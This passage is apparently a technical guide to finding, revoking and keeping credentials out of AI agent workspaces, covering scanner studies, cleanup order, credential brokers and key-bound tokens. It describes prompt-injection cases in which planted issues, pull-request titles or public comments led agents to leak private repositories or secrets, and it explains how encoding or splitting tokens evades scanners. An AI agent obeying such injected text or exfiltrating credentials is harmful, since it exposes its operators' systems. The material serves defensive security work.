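Encoding a secret changes the text that a scanner looks for. In base64, a token that begins with `ghp_` begins with `Z2hwX` instead. Docker encodes the user name and password together in `config.json`, so the encoded form of the password also depends on the length of the user name. A scanner has to decode the text first. Aikido, which sponsors Betterleaks, says in *Gitleaks alternatives* that the tool does this even for credentials encoded two or three times. Git also compresses the commits it stores, so a plain text search of the disk misses a password in an old commit.

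Encryption hides even more credentials from scanners. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on credentials in one organisation's live web applications. Developers had encrypted 37 of the 194 credentials and left the decryption key in the same code. Eight of the nine scanners missed all 37.

A script can also split a token, as in `"ghp_" + rest`, which hides it from a scanner just as a line break hides it from GitHub's log masking.

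A scanner can miss even an intact token because of the character next to it. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) placed each generated credential in different surroundings, such as a configuration file, a web address or a function call. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, found an AWS key in quotation marks but missed the same key when a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand followed it. Gitleaks had this problem with six of the nine credential types it otherwise detected.

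Gitleaks didn't accept a backslash after a key either, which could matter for agents' session files. These files are mostly JSON, which writes a line break as `\n`, so a key at the end of a line of output has a backslash directly after it. The version that Mishra tested, 8.21.2, would presumably miss an AWS key there.

Ordinary passwords are the hardest to recognise. *AssetHarvester (2024)* tested nine scanners on 2,114 database secrets from 188 repositories, and none found more than 41%. Some rejected real passwords for having too little entropy. The paper's own tool traced which values a program passed to its database functions, and found 90% of the secrets. This works for source code, but not for a password in a log or a chat message. Chen and colleagues note that existing detectors look for secrets in code, while in agent skills they also appear in written instructions and printed output.

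### How many secrets scanners find

A scanner's precision is the share of its reports that are real secrets, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it reports. An operator wastes time on false reports when precision is low, but low recall leaves working credentials in the workspace.

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public repositories containing 15,084 labelled copies of 4,457 distinct secrets. Mishra used 400 generated credentials of ten types, and Gorijala used the 194 credentials from live applications. The table gives recall for distinct secrets.

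| Study | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basak and colleagues, 2023 | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| Basak and colleagues, 2023 | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| Basak and colleagues, 2023 | GitHub's own scanner | 75% | 36% |
| Mishra, 2026 | Gitleaks | 100% | 80% to 90% |
| Mishra, 2026 | TruffleHog | 100% | 60% |
| Mishra, 2026 | Mishra's own scanner | About 96% | 100% |
| Gorijala, 2026 | TruffleHog, with six added rules | 90% | 37% |
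| Gorijala, 2026 | Gorijala's own scanner | 86% | 78% |

The 2023 results are out of date because both Gitleaks and TruffleHog have changed since. The newer results also need caution, because Mishra and Gorijala each wrote the scanner that came top in their own test, and Mishra found no statistically significant difference in recall between the three tools. Results also depend heavily on the test material. Mishra ran TruffleHog without live verification, and it found 67% of the credentials when each was alone in a file but 83% in a realistic settings file, partly because it looks for an AWS key and its matching secret together.

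None of these tests used an agent's workspace, which contains more logs and conversation records than a repository does. Gorijala's finding that 27 of the 194 credentials (13.9%) were missed by all nine scanners is probably the best guide to what scanners miss. People found those 27 by reading the code. Adding rules for an organisation's own credential types helps a lot. On a subset of 129 credentials, six extra rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7% to about 50%.

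Language models are good at sorting real secrets from false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used 761 regular expressions to propose candidates, then had a model judge each from the 200 characters around it. A small model that can run on a local server scored 0.985 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Passwords that the regular expressions missed never reached the model, so the score doesn't account for them.

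A model that reads whole files can find credentials that most scanners miss. In Gorijala's study, Claude Opus 4.7 found all three plain text passwords, while eight of the nine scanners found none. Gorijala had used the same model to help build the list of credentials, so its overall score can't be fairly compared with the scanners' scores. Running a hosted model over a workspace sends the secrets to the model's provider, which creates another copy of each.

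### Searching for a known credential

An operator who already has a credential can search for its exact text, which avoids most of these problems:

```
$ grep -rlF -f - ~ /tmp /var/log
```

The command waits for the operator to paste the credential, press Enter and then Ctrl-D. It prints the names of matching files and keeps the credential out of the shell history. The operator should clear the terminal afterwards and avoid entering an empty line, which matches almost every file. The search misses compressed, encrypted and split copies. Base64 copies need separate searches because the same text can take three forms depending on its position.

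The other difficulty is knowing where to look. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, analysed a credential-stealing program called Mini Shai-Hulud and found that it looks for over 80 environment variables. It also checks over 130 file paths, among them npm's settings file, the SSH key directory and the file where AWS keeps static keys. An operator who checks a dozen familiar files covers less than a tenth of those paths. Even the full list can't include locations that exist on only one machine, such as a `/tmp/backup` directory that an agent created.

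### The chance of finding all 40 copies

Suppose a workspace contains 40 copies of various credentials, and a search finds each with a probability of 0.95. If each result is independent of the others, the chance of finding every copy is:

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

The search finds all 40 copies only about 13% of the time and misses two on average. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, it would need to find each one with a probability of about 0.9987. No scanner in the studies above comes close to this on realistic material.

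GitGuardian examined data that attackers had stolen from 6,943 developer machines and build servers, and found 294,842 copies of 33,185 distinct secrets. This is an average of about 42 copies per machine and nine per secret, although a few machines with very many copies raise the average.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic because a scanner tends to miss similar copies together. In Mishra's comparison, each scanner found either all 40 samples of a credential type or none. A scanner with no rule for a company's internal tokens will miss every copy of them.

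Suppose instead that the 40 copies fall into four groups of ten, such as session files, configuration files, logs and backups. The search has a 0.95 probability of finding all of a group, and otherwise misses the whole group. The chance of finding everything rises to 0.95⁴, or about 81%, but a failure leaves at least ten copies. The same scanner would miss the same copies again, so a clean second scan is weak evidence that no copies remain. A different scanner is more useful. In the 2023 study, TruffleHog found 334 distinct secrets that neither Gitleaks nor a third scanner, SpectralOps, had reported.

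### Copies and distinct credentials

Revoking credentials at the issuer avoids most of this work, because the effort grows with the number of distinct credentials, not the number of copies. If all 40 copies are of the running example's four credentials, the operator has to revoke them at four services, and another 100 copies of the same credentials wouldn't add any steps.

The operator also needs to find only one copy of each credential. If a poor scanner has an independent 50% chance of finding each of ten copies, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding all ten but a 99.9% chance of finding at least one. Basak and colleagues measured a similar difference on real repositories, where TruffleHog reported 52% of the distinct secrets but only 31% of the copies. For GitHub's scanner, the figures were 36% and 3%. Many services also list the credentials they have issued, so the operator may not need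 to find any copies.

Deleting copies is still worthwhile for credentials that nobody can revoke, such as some self-contained tokens, and for unlisted credentials that the agent created.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

People often leave leaked secrets active even when revoking them would be quick. GitGuardian retested a set of secrets that it had found in public repositories in 2022 and confirmed as working. In January 2026, 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier.

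GitGuardian sells tools for finding and replacing secrets, so it benefits from a high figure. In December 2026 it also sponsored an article on automated replacement, Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). The figure covers only secrets in public code that GitGuardian can test automatically, and the rate for agents' workspaces could be quite different. Still, testing directly whether a credential works leaves little room for interpretation.

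Sonar, which also sells secret detection, quotes a much shorter time from Verizon's 2025 data breach report, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. Verizon's figure probably covers only secrets that someone eventually dealt with, because the median for all leaked secrets can't be 94 days if most still work after four years.

Both periods are much longer than an attacker needs. The Help Net Security article describes a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 in which an AI agent found a leaked secret on GitHub and used it to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. The agent began taking data from a store of passwords and keys five minutes after starting its search.

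### What remains after a file is deleted

Some deleted files survive because a process still has them open, and `lsof +L1` lists these. Ending the processes releases the space, but the old contents stay on the disk until something overwrites them.

The `shred` command overwrites a file before deleting it. This works only if the new data goes to the same place on disk as the old, which often doesn't happen. Many editors save a change by writing a new file and giving it the old one's name. If a developer removes the password from `.env` in such an editor, the earlier version remains in free space, and `shred` overwrites only the new file.

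Filesystems can keep further copies. Most use a journal, a record of changes that helps them recover from a crash. Ext4, a common Linux filesystem, normally journals information about files but not their contents, although an administrator can have it journal both. Btrfs and Apple's APFS write changed data to a new location, so overwriting a file doesn't erase the old data.

Overwriting a file on a solid-state drive usually leaves the old data behind, where it is not visible to the operating system. The drive spreads writes across its memory cells to make them last longer, so the new data usually goes into different cells, and the old ones are erased later, on the drive's own schedule. Only an erase command for the whole drive, or destroying the key of an encrypted drive, makes all the old data unreadable.

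Credentials in memory can also reach the disk. When memory runs short, Linux moves some of its contents to swap space, and a laptop that hibernates saves nearly all of them. If a program crashes, the system may save its memory in a file for debugging.

| Where the contents remain | Who can usually read them | What removes them |
|---|---|---|
| A deleted file that a process has open | The same user or an administrator | Ending the process, which leaves the contents in free space |
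| Free disk space or a journal | An administrator, or anyone who has the unencrypted disk | Overwriting, where the filesystem allows it, or destroying the disk's encryption key |
| Old flash cells | Someone with the drive and specialist equipment | The drive's own erase command, or destroying the encryption key |
| Swap space | An administrator, or anyone who has the unencrypted disk | Restarting, if the system encrypts swap with a new key each time |
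| Unused memory inside a running process | The same user, if the system permits debugging, or an administrator | Ending the process |
| Memory that an ended process has released | Someone with control of the kernel or a snapshot of the machine's memory | Reuse, because Linux clears memory before giving it to another process, or switching the machine off |

In most incidents, ordinary files matter more than the remnants of deleted ones. Another agent under the same account can open a forgotten session file, but it can't read free disk space without administrator rights. Remnants matter more if the agent had those rights or if someone is about to sell the disk. Encrypting the disk from the start makes most remnants unreadable without the key, but it doesn't stop programs from reading files while the machine is running.

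### Destroying a workspace instead of cleaning it

Destroying a workspace removes every file in it, including copies of a credential that nobody found. Suppose there are 40 copies and the operator has an independent 95% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding them all is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. If 34 of the copies are inside the agent's virtual machine, deleting the machine and its disk removes those 34, and the operator has to find only the other six. The chance of finding all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%.

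Scrubbing works best when the workspace has a clear boundary. Deleting a Docker container removes the files written inside it, but leaves named volumes and any directories shared with the host. If a developer shared `~/.aws` from a laptop with the container, the AWS credentials stored there remain. Images, snapshots and backups also survive and have to be cleaned separately.

The operator has to save any unfinished work first, and this can bring secrets back. Copying the whole project directory to a new machine also copies `.env` and `.git/config`. Saving only the changed source files, after reviewing them, is safer.

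Few developers would erase a laptop because an agent had used it for a morning, so cleaning may be the only realistic choice on a laptop. That is a good reason to run agents in a disposable virtual machine.

### A safe order of steps

For routine replacement of credentials, GitGuardian recommends revoking the old one last. The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026), an article that promotes the company's products, explains that a team should create the new credential, switch every program to it and watch for problems before it revokes the original. This prevents outages. Cutting off an agent has the opposite priority, because each minute of delay gives the agent more time to act. The following order suits most cases:

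1. **Cut off the agent's sign-in.** Otherwise the agent can replace each credential as the operator revokes it. For AWS Identity Center roles, the deny policy comes first.
2. **Block the workspace's network connections, but leave it running.** This stops programs there from using any credential over the network, including those the operator doesn't know about. It also preserves the evidence in memory.
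3. **List the distinct credentials.** Process environments, configuration files, session files and the issuers' own records all help. Process environments disappear when the processes end, so this has to come before killing them.
4. **Revoke each credential at its issuer, from another machine.** The operator should revoke the known ones immediately, without waiting for a complete list, and start with any that can create others. Some revocation requests need the credential itself, so revocation has to come before deletion. The operator should also look for credentials that the agent created during the day.
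5. **Kill the whole process tree.** If a supervisor restarts a program after this, the program can no longer log in with the old credential.
6. **Destroy the workspace or delete the copies.** Running programs can write a secret back to a file that the operator has just cleaned, so they have to stop first. The operator should then deal with copies outside the workspace.
7. **Verify the result.** The operator tries each old credential from another machine and checks the services' logs for later use.

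The last step needs a copy of each revoked credential, so the operator should keep one in a password manager until the tests are finished. If an old credential, such as a database password, fails, the operator should also check that its replacement works from the same machine, because a blocked connection could make both fail.

A service's confirmation isn't enough to show that a revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of deciding this, using eight test cases. Accepting proof that a receiver had stored the notice gave seven false positives. Waiting for every gateway to confirm that it was enforcing the revocation still gave five. Their full check, which also looked for new changes to files and databases, gave none.

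### Proving that an agent's access has ended

Nobody can prove that no copy of a credential exists, since one could be on a machine the operator doesn't know about. It is more practical to prove that the agent's authority can no longer cause anything new to happen. Zhu and Wang call this state root-scoped quiescence. A root is an original grant of authority, such as permission to do a task, from which an agent's credentials and queued jobs derive. Work that has separate permission from another root can continue.

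The protocol follows a similar order to the steps above. A central record first retires the grant, so nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service then installs a fence, a rule that rejects any further action under the retired grant, and reports what it accepted earlier. The protocol also tracks each message between services. Otherwise, one service could report an empty queue just before sending a message, and another could report an empty queue just before receiving it. Both reports would be true, but they would miss the message in transit.

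A verifier examines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and nothing can still act under the retired grant |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows a specific problem, such as a running job or an undelivered message |
| Indeterminate | The evidence shows no specific problem, but some of it is missing, out of date or contradictory |

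A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, and waiting longer never turns either of the last two verdicts into the first.

When a verifier can't observe a service, its only sound verdict is "indeterminate". Suppose an outside provider accepts jobs but offers no way to list them, block them or see when they finish. The verifier receives the same evidence whether or not the agent left a job there, so "quiescent" and "not quiescent" would each be wrong in one of the two cases.

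Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all had the expected result. In five of them, a worker had already scheduled an action before the operator intervened. In two of these five, the operator only cancelled the task, and the action still went through even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. It also went through in the one case where the operator retired the grant without installing a fence. In the two cases with a fence, the service rejected the action. Other cases covered restarts, messages in transit and services that provided no evidence. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

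The tests used harmless records on a local system and involved no outside provider, so they show that the program follows its own rules, not that the protocol works with real services. The proof also assumes a complete list of the services the agent could affect, each with a fence that nothing can bypass. A forgotten service would make a "quiescent" verdict wrong. Even a correct verdict doesn't undo earlier actions or erase what the agent has already read, and copies of credentials that no longer work can remain on disk.

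The verdicts are still a useful way to record an incident. Suppose the operator in the running example has finished the steps by 16:00 and found the following:

| Credential | Evidence at 16:00 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS session | AWS denies a test request, and its logs show no newer session | Closed |
| Git token | GitHub rejects it, and the account has no new keys | Closed |
| Database password | The old password fails, but a test server running the agent's 11:30 image still has a connection open | Known problem |
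| Kubernetes certificate | Alice's permissions are gone, but there is no log of the tokens she could have requested that morning | Unknown |

The overall verdict is "not quiescent" because the database connection is still open. Once the operator closes it, the verdict becomes "indeterminate", since nobody can tell whether the agent requested Kubernetes tokens. It stays indeterminate until the operator recreates the service accounts and, if necessary, replaces the certificate authority.

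## Keeping usable credentials out of the workspace

The cleanup in the running example took two hours and was inconclusive, because working credentials had been in the workspace all morning. A credential broker, a service outside the workspace that adds credentials to the agent's requests, avoids much of this. The agent can use GitHub, for instance, without having a GitHub token. Another approach leaves a token in the workspace but ties it to a private key that nobody can copy.

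### A request through a credential broker

Cloudflare, which hosts sandboxes for agents, lets developers write a broker as a short function called an outbound handler. One for GitHub might look like this:

```
AgentSandbox.outboundByHost = {
  "api.github.com": (request, env) => {
    const withLogin = new Request(request);
    withLogin.headers.set("Authorization", `Bearer ${env.GITHUB_TOKEN}`);
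    return fetch(withLogin);
  },
};
```

Suppose a command in the sandbox asks GitHub to open a pull request. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* and Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), the request goes through these steps:

1. The command sends an HTTPS request to `api.github.com` without a login.
2. A process outside the sandbox intercepts the connection. It has to decrypt the request before a handler can change it, so it answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts.
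3. Cloudflare compares the destination with a list of denied hosts, then with a list of allowed hosts if the developer has set one.
4. If the destination passes, Cloudflare runs the handler for that host. The handler can apply rules of its own, such as refusing any request that would change data.
5. The handler adds the token, which exists only outside the sandbox, and sends the request on to GitHub.
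6. GitHub's response returns through the handler to the command.

Anyone with the private key behind the certificate in step 2 could impersonate any website to the sandbox. Cloudflare creates a separate key for each sandbox and keeps it outside that sandbox. Some programs have their own list of trusted certificates and reject this one until the developer adds it to that list.

Some programs won't start without an API key in their environment. Docker's sandboxes give them a placeholder, such as `proxy-managed`, and a proxy on the developer's machine writes the real key into each request, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. The proxy normally gets the key from the operating system's keychain. OpenAI offers something similar for its hosted containers, where the model and its commands receive only a name such as `$API_KEY`.

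A placeholder spreads in the same way as a real credential, but it is useless to anyone who finds a copy.

The proxy can expose a secret if it replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request. The August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that did this for custom secrets in requests to approved hosts. If an approved host accepted public comments, an attacker could have told the agent to post the placeholder in one, and the proxy would have replaced it with the real secret. Docker's proxy now replaces the placeholder only in specified headers.

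### Cutting off the agent at the broker

The operator can cut off the agent's GitHub access by removing the rule that adds a token to its requests, using `sbx secret rm github` in Docker or the `removeOutboundByHost` function in Cloudflare. Requests from the workspace then reach GitHub without a token. Nobody has to look for copies, because the workspace never had the token. The token remains valid, so other agents and people who rely on it can keep working.

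When a rule changes, Cloudflare applies it from the next request, even on connections already open. This avoids the problem with PostgreSQL, which keeps a connection open after the password changes.

An operator can still get this step wrong, because removing a narrow rule may bring a wider one into effect. In Docker's system, removing a sandbox's own secret restores any global secret for the same service. Cloudflare checks rules for a single sandbox before rules for all sandboxes of its type, so removing a single-sandbox rule can leave the wider rule in force. Adding the host to the denied list is safer, since Cloudflare checks that list before any handler.

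Brokers can also keep old values. Docker's proxy can fetch a key from a password manager such as 1Password, and by default it reuses the result for 55 minutes. If the operator deletes the key from 1Password but doesn't change Docker's settings, the proxy can keep using its cached copy for the rest of that time. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, takes a snapshot of its stored secrets when a run executes its first command. Deleting a secret after that doesn't affect the run, so the operator has to end the run as well. A broker spread over several servers could fail like the gateways that Liu and colleagues tested, half of which never received the revocation.

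### What a process can do before the cutoff

Until the operator removes the rule, every process in the workspace can use the broker. Cloudflare's handler receives the sandbox's identifier, which doesn't show whether a request came from the agent, its development server or a malicious package. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a broker for AI agents in healthcare, acknowledges that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to the proxy, though not to the credentials. The attacker can't steal a key for later use, but can still delete a repository through the broker if it allows that request.

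Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with legitimate access acts on someone else's instructions, and each request looks valid to the service. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth doesn't prevent it, because OAuth checks the token and its permissions but not who influenced the request.

The main remedy is for the broker to allow fewer requests. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that gives the agent a handle for one narrow purpose, such as sending POST requests to a single address on one server. The handle works only in the session that requested it, for a limited time and number of calls. Before using the credential, the broker also checks that the body of each request has the expected structure, and refuses the request if it doesn't. This is much stricter than adding a token to everything sent to GitHub, but someone has to write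 a rule for each kind of request the agent needs.

A broker also has to recognise its callers, which can mean putting a limited credential back in the workspace. OpenClaw puts a random password for its proxy in the `HTTPS_PROXY` variable, which child processes inherit, and changes the password for every run. According to 21st.dev's *Security & limits*, the company's sandboxes receive a short-lived token that works only at the company's proxy. Both are much less valuable than a GitHub token, but an operator should make sure that they stop working too.

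The broker's rules apply only to traffic that goes through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, lists three ways to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway. A command-line check can find built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's, and a locked-down network can make the gateway the only way out. The third way, which the paper describes as the strongest, is to keep the credentials only at the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

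### Responses that contain a credential

Some requests create new credentials. If the agent uses the broker to ask a cloud provider for temporary keys, the response contains those keys. The handler above returns every response unchanged, so the keys would reach the workspace and work without the broker. Removing the rule at 14:00 wouldn't affect them.

When a supported agent signs in through OAuth, Docker's proxy keeps the real token and gives the sandbox a placeholder. A developer who packages an agent for Docker's sandboxes can turn this off with the `passthrough` setting. The August version of the documentation warned that third-party agents didn't have this protection, so a login inside the sandbox stored the real token there.

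A service can also send back the credential that the broker added, for example in an error message that repeats the request. Docker searches responses for its custom secrets and masks them, including copies in base64 and two other encodings. Docker says masking can't guarantee that a secret stays hidden, because a service might split the value across several fields or send it over a WebSocket connection, which the proxy doesn't inspect.

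OpenAI's example sends a test secret to a website that repeats the headers it receives, then asks the model to report what it sees. OpenAI says secret values never appear in the model's context, so its system presumably masks the response, although the documentation covers only outgoing requests. The more cautious Java version discards the response and asks only for the status code.

The agent can also gain lasting access without receiving any secret, by using the broker to add its own SSH key to the developer's GitHub account. A broker can block that request, but if it doesn't, the operator should check the account for new keys.

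### The running example behind a broker

If the agent in the running example had worked behind Cloudflare's broker, only one of its four credentials would have been easy to keep out of the workspace:

| Credential | How the client authenticates | What a broker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Git token | Sends the token in an HTTPS header | Add the header |
| AWS keys | Signs each request with the secret key | Sign the request itself |
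| Kubernetes certificate | Proves that it has the private key as the connection opens | Make its own connection to the cluster with the certificate |
| Database password | Logs in through PostgreSQL's own protocol | Support that protocol |

Cloudflare's handlers cover only web traffic on ports 80 and 443. PostgreSQL normally uses port 5432, and the example's Kubernetes cluster uses 6443. Traffic to those ports bypasses the handlers if the sandbox has open internet access, and Cloudflare blocks it if internet access is off. The development server would therefore have needed either a separate database proxy or a real password in its environment, and the container image from 11:30 could still have contained that password.

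SSH has the same problem. By default, Docker forwards the developer's SSH agent into the sandbox, where any process can ask it for signatures. Jin and colleagues consider this access too broad because it is hard to limit how the signatures are used. In their design, the broker connects to the server and runs the command itself, after checking the command against an approved template and the server's key against one on record.

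### The broker as a target

A broker may hold credentials for hundreds of agents, so breaking into it is worth far more to an attacker than breaking into one workspace. Jin and colleagues call their own broker a high-value target. Their design assumes the attacker doesn't have administrator access to the machine, and they propose running the broker's most sensitive code in a part of the processor isolated from the operating system.

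Docker's broker runs on the developer's machine, so it is important to separate that machine from the sandbox. On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker stores the secrets in a file that any process with the right permissions can read. The proxy can also run a command to fetch a secret. If that command is a script in a directory shared with the sandbox, the agent could edit the script and have the proxy run it outside the sandbox. Docker therefore recommends keeping such scripts, and everything they load, out of writable shared directories.

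Anthropic adopted a similar separation for its hosted agents. At first it ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that giving the credentials fewer permissions instead would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with them, and the guess could become wrong as models improved. Anthropic now keeps OAuth tokens for outside tools in a vault, and a proxy fetches them when Claude calls a tool.

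For Git, Anthropic uses each repository's token to clone the code and then connects the token to the local remote. Anthropic says the agent never handles the token. A developer who copies this approach should run `git remote -v` in the sandbox to check that the token isn't in the remote's URL.

### Tokens bound to a private key

A key-bound token, unlike a bearer token, works only if the client proves that it has a particular private key. Mutual TLS and DPoP are two common ways to do this.

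In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents one and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key. The token issuer can put the client certificate's fingerprint in the access token, and the service then rejects the token on any connection that uses a different certificate.

With DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", the client creates a key pair, and the issuer puts the public key's fingerprint in the token. The client sends the token with each request, along with a short statement signed with the private key. The statement contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. Someone who finds the token in the agent program's log can't produce a valid statement for a new request without the private key.

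Both methods fail if the attacker can also copy the private key, as they can with the kubeconfig in the running example. Hardware such as a TPM, a security chip found in most recent PCs, can create a key and use it without revealing it. The operating system sends data to the chip and receives a signature.

A process still running on the machine may be able to request those signatures too. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes how the attack changes from reading the key to persuading the agent to use it. A leftover child process doesn't need to persuade the agent if its user account can access the chip. It could also sign DPoP statements dated in the future and send them elsewhere for later use, unless the service requires each statement to include a value it has just issued.

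Virtual machines need extra care because their TPM is often software that stores its keys in a file on the host. A full copy of the machine may include that file.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes a system that combines hardware keys with limits on what an agent may do with them. The paper, from November 2026, starts from five incidents and gives an expected result for each:

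| Incident | What happened | Expected result with the design |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP prompt injection, 2025 | A malicious issue made an agent copy private repositories into a public pull request | Contained, because the agent may use only named repositories |
| Comment and Control, 2026 | A pull request's title took over several coding agents in build systems, and they leaked secrets | Blocked, because the agents' environments contain no secrets |
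| Coding-agent exploits, 2025–2026 | Branch names and settings files in repositories leaked tokens and bypassed safeguards | Contained, because the checks run outside the agent |
| Nx "s1ngularity", 2025 | Malicious packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, partly by using the AI tools installed there | Blocked, because there are no credentials on disk |
| Shai-Hulud worm, 2025–2026 | A worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and published itself in its victims' packages | Blocked, because a person has to approve each release |

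Ganesan identifies four classes of failure behind them:

- **Ambient bearer secrets:** any program on the machine can read the credentials, and they work from anywhere.
- **In-agent controls:** the safeguards run inside the agent, so text that misleads the agent can also disable them.
- **Over-broad scope:** credentials allow more than the task needs and last longer.
- **Missing attribution:** services can't tell an agent's actions from those of the person it works for.

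The authenticator is a background program that runs separately from the agent and keeps a different hardware key for each agent and service. When a developer registers an agent, the authenticator shows a summary of what the agent may do and when that permission expires. The developer signs this summary, called a mandate, with a passkey, a key that lets people log in with a fingerprint or face instead of a password.

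To log in to a service, the agent asks the authenticator for a signature. The agent program takes the service's address from the live connection, so the model can't choose it and a prompt injection can't trick the authenticator into signing in to a fake GitHub site. The authenticator checks the mandate and, for high-risk actions, also asks the developer to approve that specific action, perhaps on a phone. The service then checks the signature and issues a short-lived token bound to the key with DPoP.

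If the organisation's sign-in service revokes the agent's access, the authenticator destroys the agent's keys. This would make every copy of a key-bound token unusable, even if the token is self-contained and the issuer can't revoke it. Requests that a process had signed in advance could still work.

Ganesan hasn't built the full system, so there are no measurements of its security, speed or ease of use. The results in the table are judgements based on the incident reports. The paper's statistics describe the existing problem, as in a survey of 5,205 open-source MCP servers where 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on static ones, while only 8.5% used OAuth.

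Some of the expected results seem optimistic. The authenticator signs only for processes it can trace to a program it launched. If the agent runs `npm install` and a malicious package starts a script, that script is a descendant of the agent and would probably pass this check. The mandate would then be the main limit on what the script could do. A request to approve a new version of a package also might not show that a worm had added code to the package.

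The paper acknowledges several limits. Most desktop systems can't reliably show which process asked for a signature, and an attacker with administrator access can defeat the check. People may approve requests without reading them. Services could also use the hardware's proofs to link an agent's activity across sites. The authenticator would have to get ordinary tokens through a broker for services that don't support the design.

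### Shorter lifetimes

The simplest alternative is to keep using bearer tokens but make them expire sooner. Suppose a token lasts *L* minutes, the agent's tools get a new one whenever the old one expires, and the operator cuts off renewal at a random moment. The current token then keeps working for anywhere from 0 to *L* minutes, with every duration equally likely, averaging *L*/2. A 15-minute token works for another 7.5 minutes on average, and a 12-hour AWS session for another six hours.

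Programs often renew tokens early so that a brief fault at the issuer doesn't interrupt them. If they renew when *r* minutes are left, a token copied at a random moment works for an average of (*L* + *r*)/2 minutes, which is longer than if they renewed on expiry. With 15-minute tokens and renewal five minutes before expiry, this is 10 minutes. The average also rises when tokens are copied from several programs at once. If *n* programs renew at unrelated times, each on expiry, the last token to expire works for an average of *nL*/(*n* + 1) minutes. With four programs and 15-minute tokens, this is 12 minutes.

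These averages apply only if nothing can renew the tokens. With `aws login`, for example, the refresh token saved beside the 15-minute keys can be used to get new ones. Cutting the keys' lifetime to one minute wouldn't help against someone who had copied both. The agent would also need 480 renewals in an eight-hour day instead of 32, and a fault of more than a minute at the issuer would stop its work.

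Workload identity lets a workspace renew its access tokens without storing a long-lived secret. The platform running the workspace gives it a signed statement of its identity, which the workspace exchanges for a short-lived access token. Cloudflare notes that many services don't accept such statements, so a company may have to build its own service to exchange them.

Even 7.5 minutes can be enough for an attack. The AI agent in the case that Microsoft disclosed needed only five.

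| Design | Someone has copied the workspace's files | A process is still running there | What ends access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute token, renewal cut off | The token works for 7.5 minutes on average | It can use the token for the same time | Expiry |
| 15-minute token and a refresh token | Both work, and the refresh token gets new access tokens | It can keep renewing its access | Revoking the refresh token, then up to 15 minutes' wait |
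| Credential broker | Placeholders don't work | It can make any request the broker allows | Removing access at the broker |
| Token bound to a hardware key | The token fails without the key | It may be able to request signatures | Destroying the key, or revoking it at the service |

For most agents that use web services, a broker is the best choice today, because it works with existing services and can cut off a running process's access at the next request. Short token lifetimes are still useful with a broker. If the broker holds 15-minute tokens and renews them outside the workspace, a token that leaks through a response expires within 15 minutes, and nothing in the workspace can renew it.
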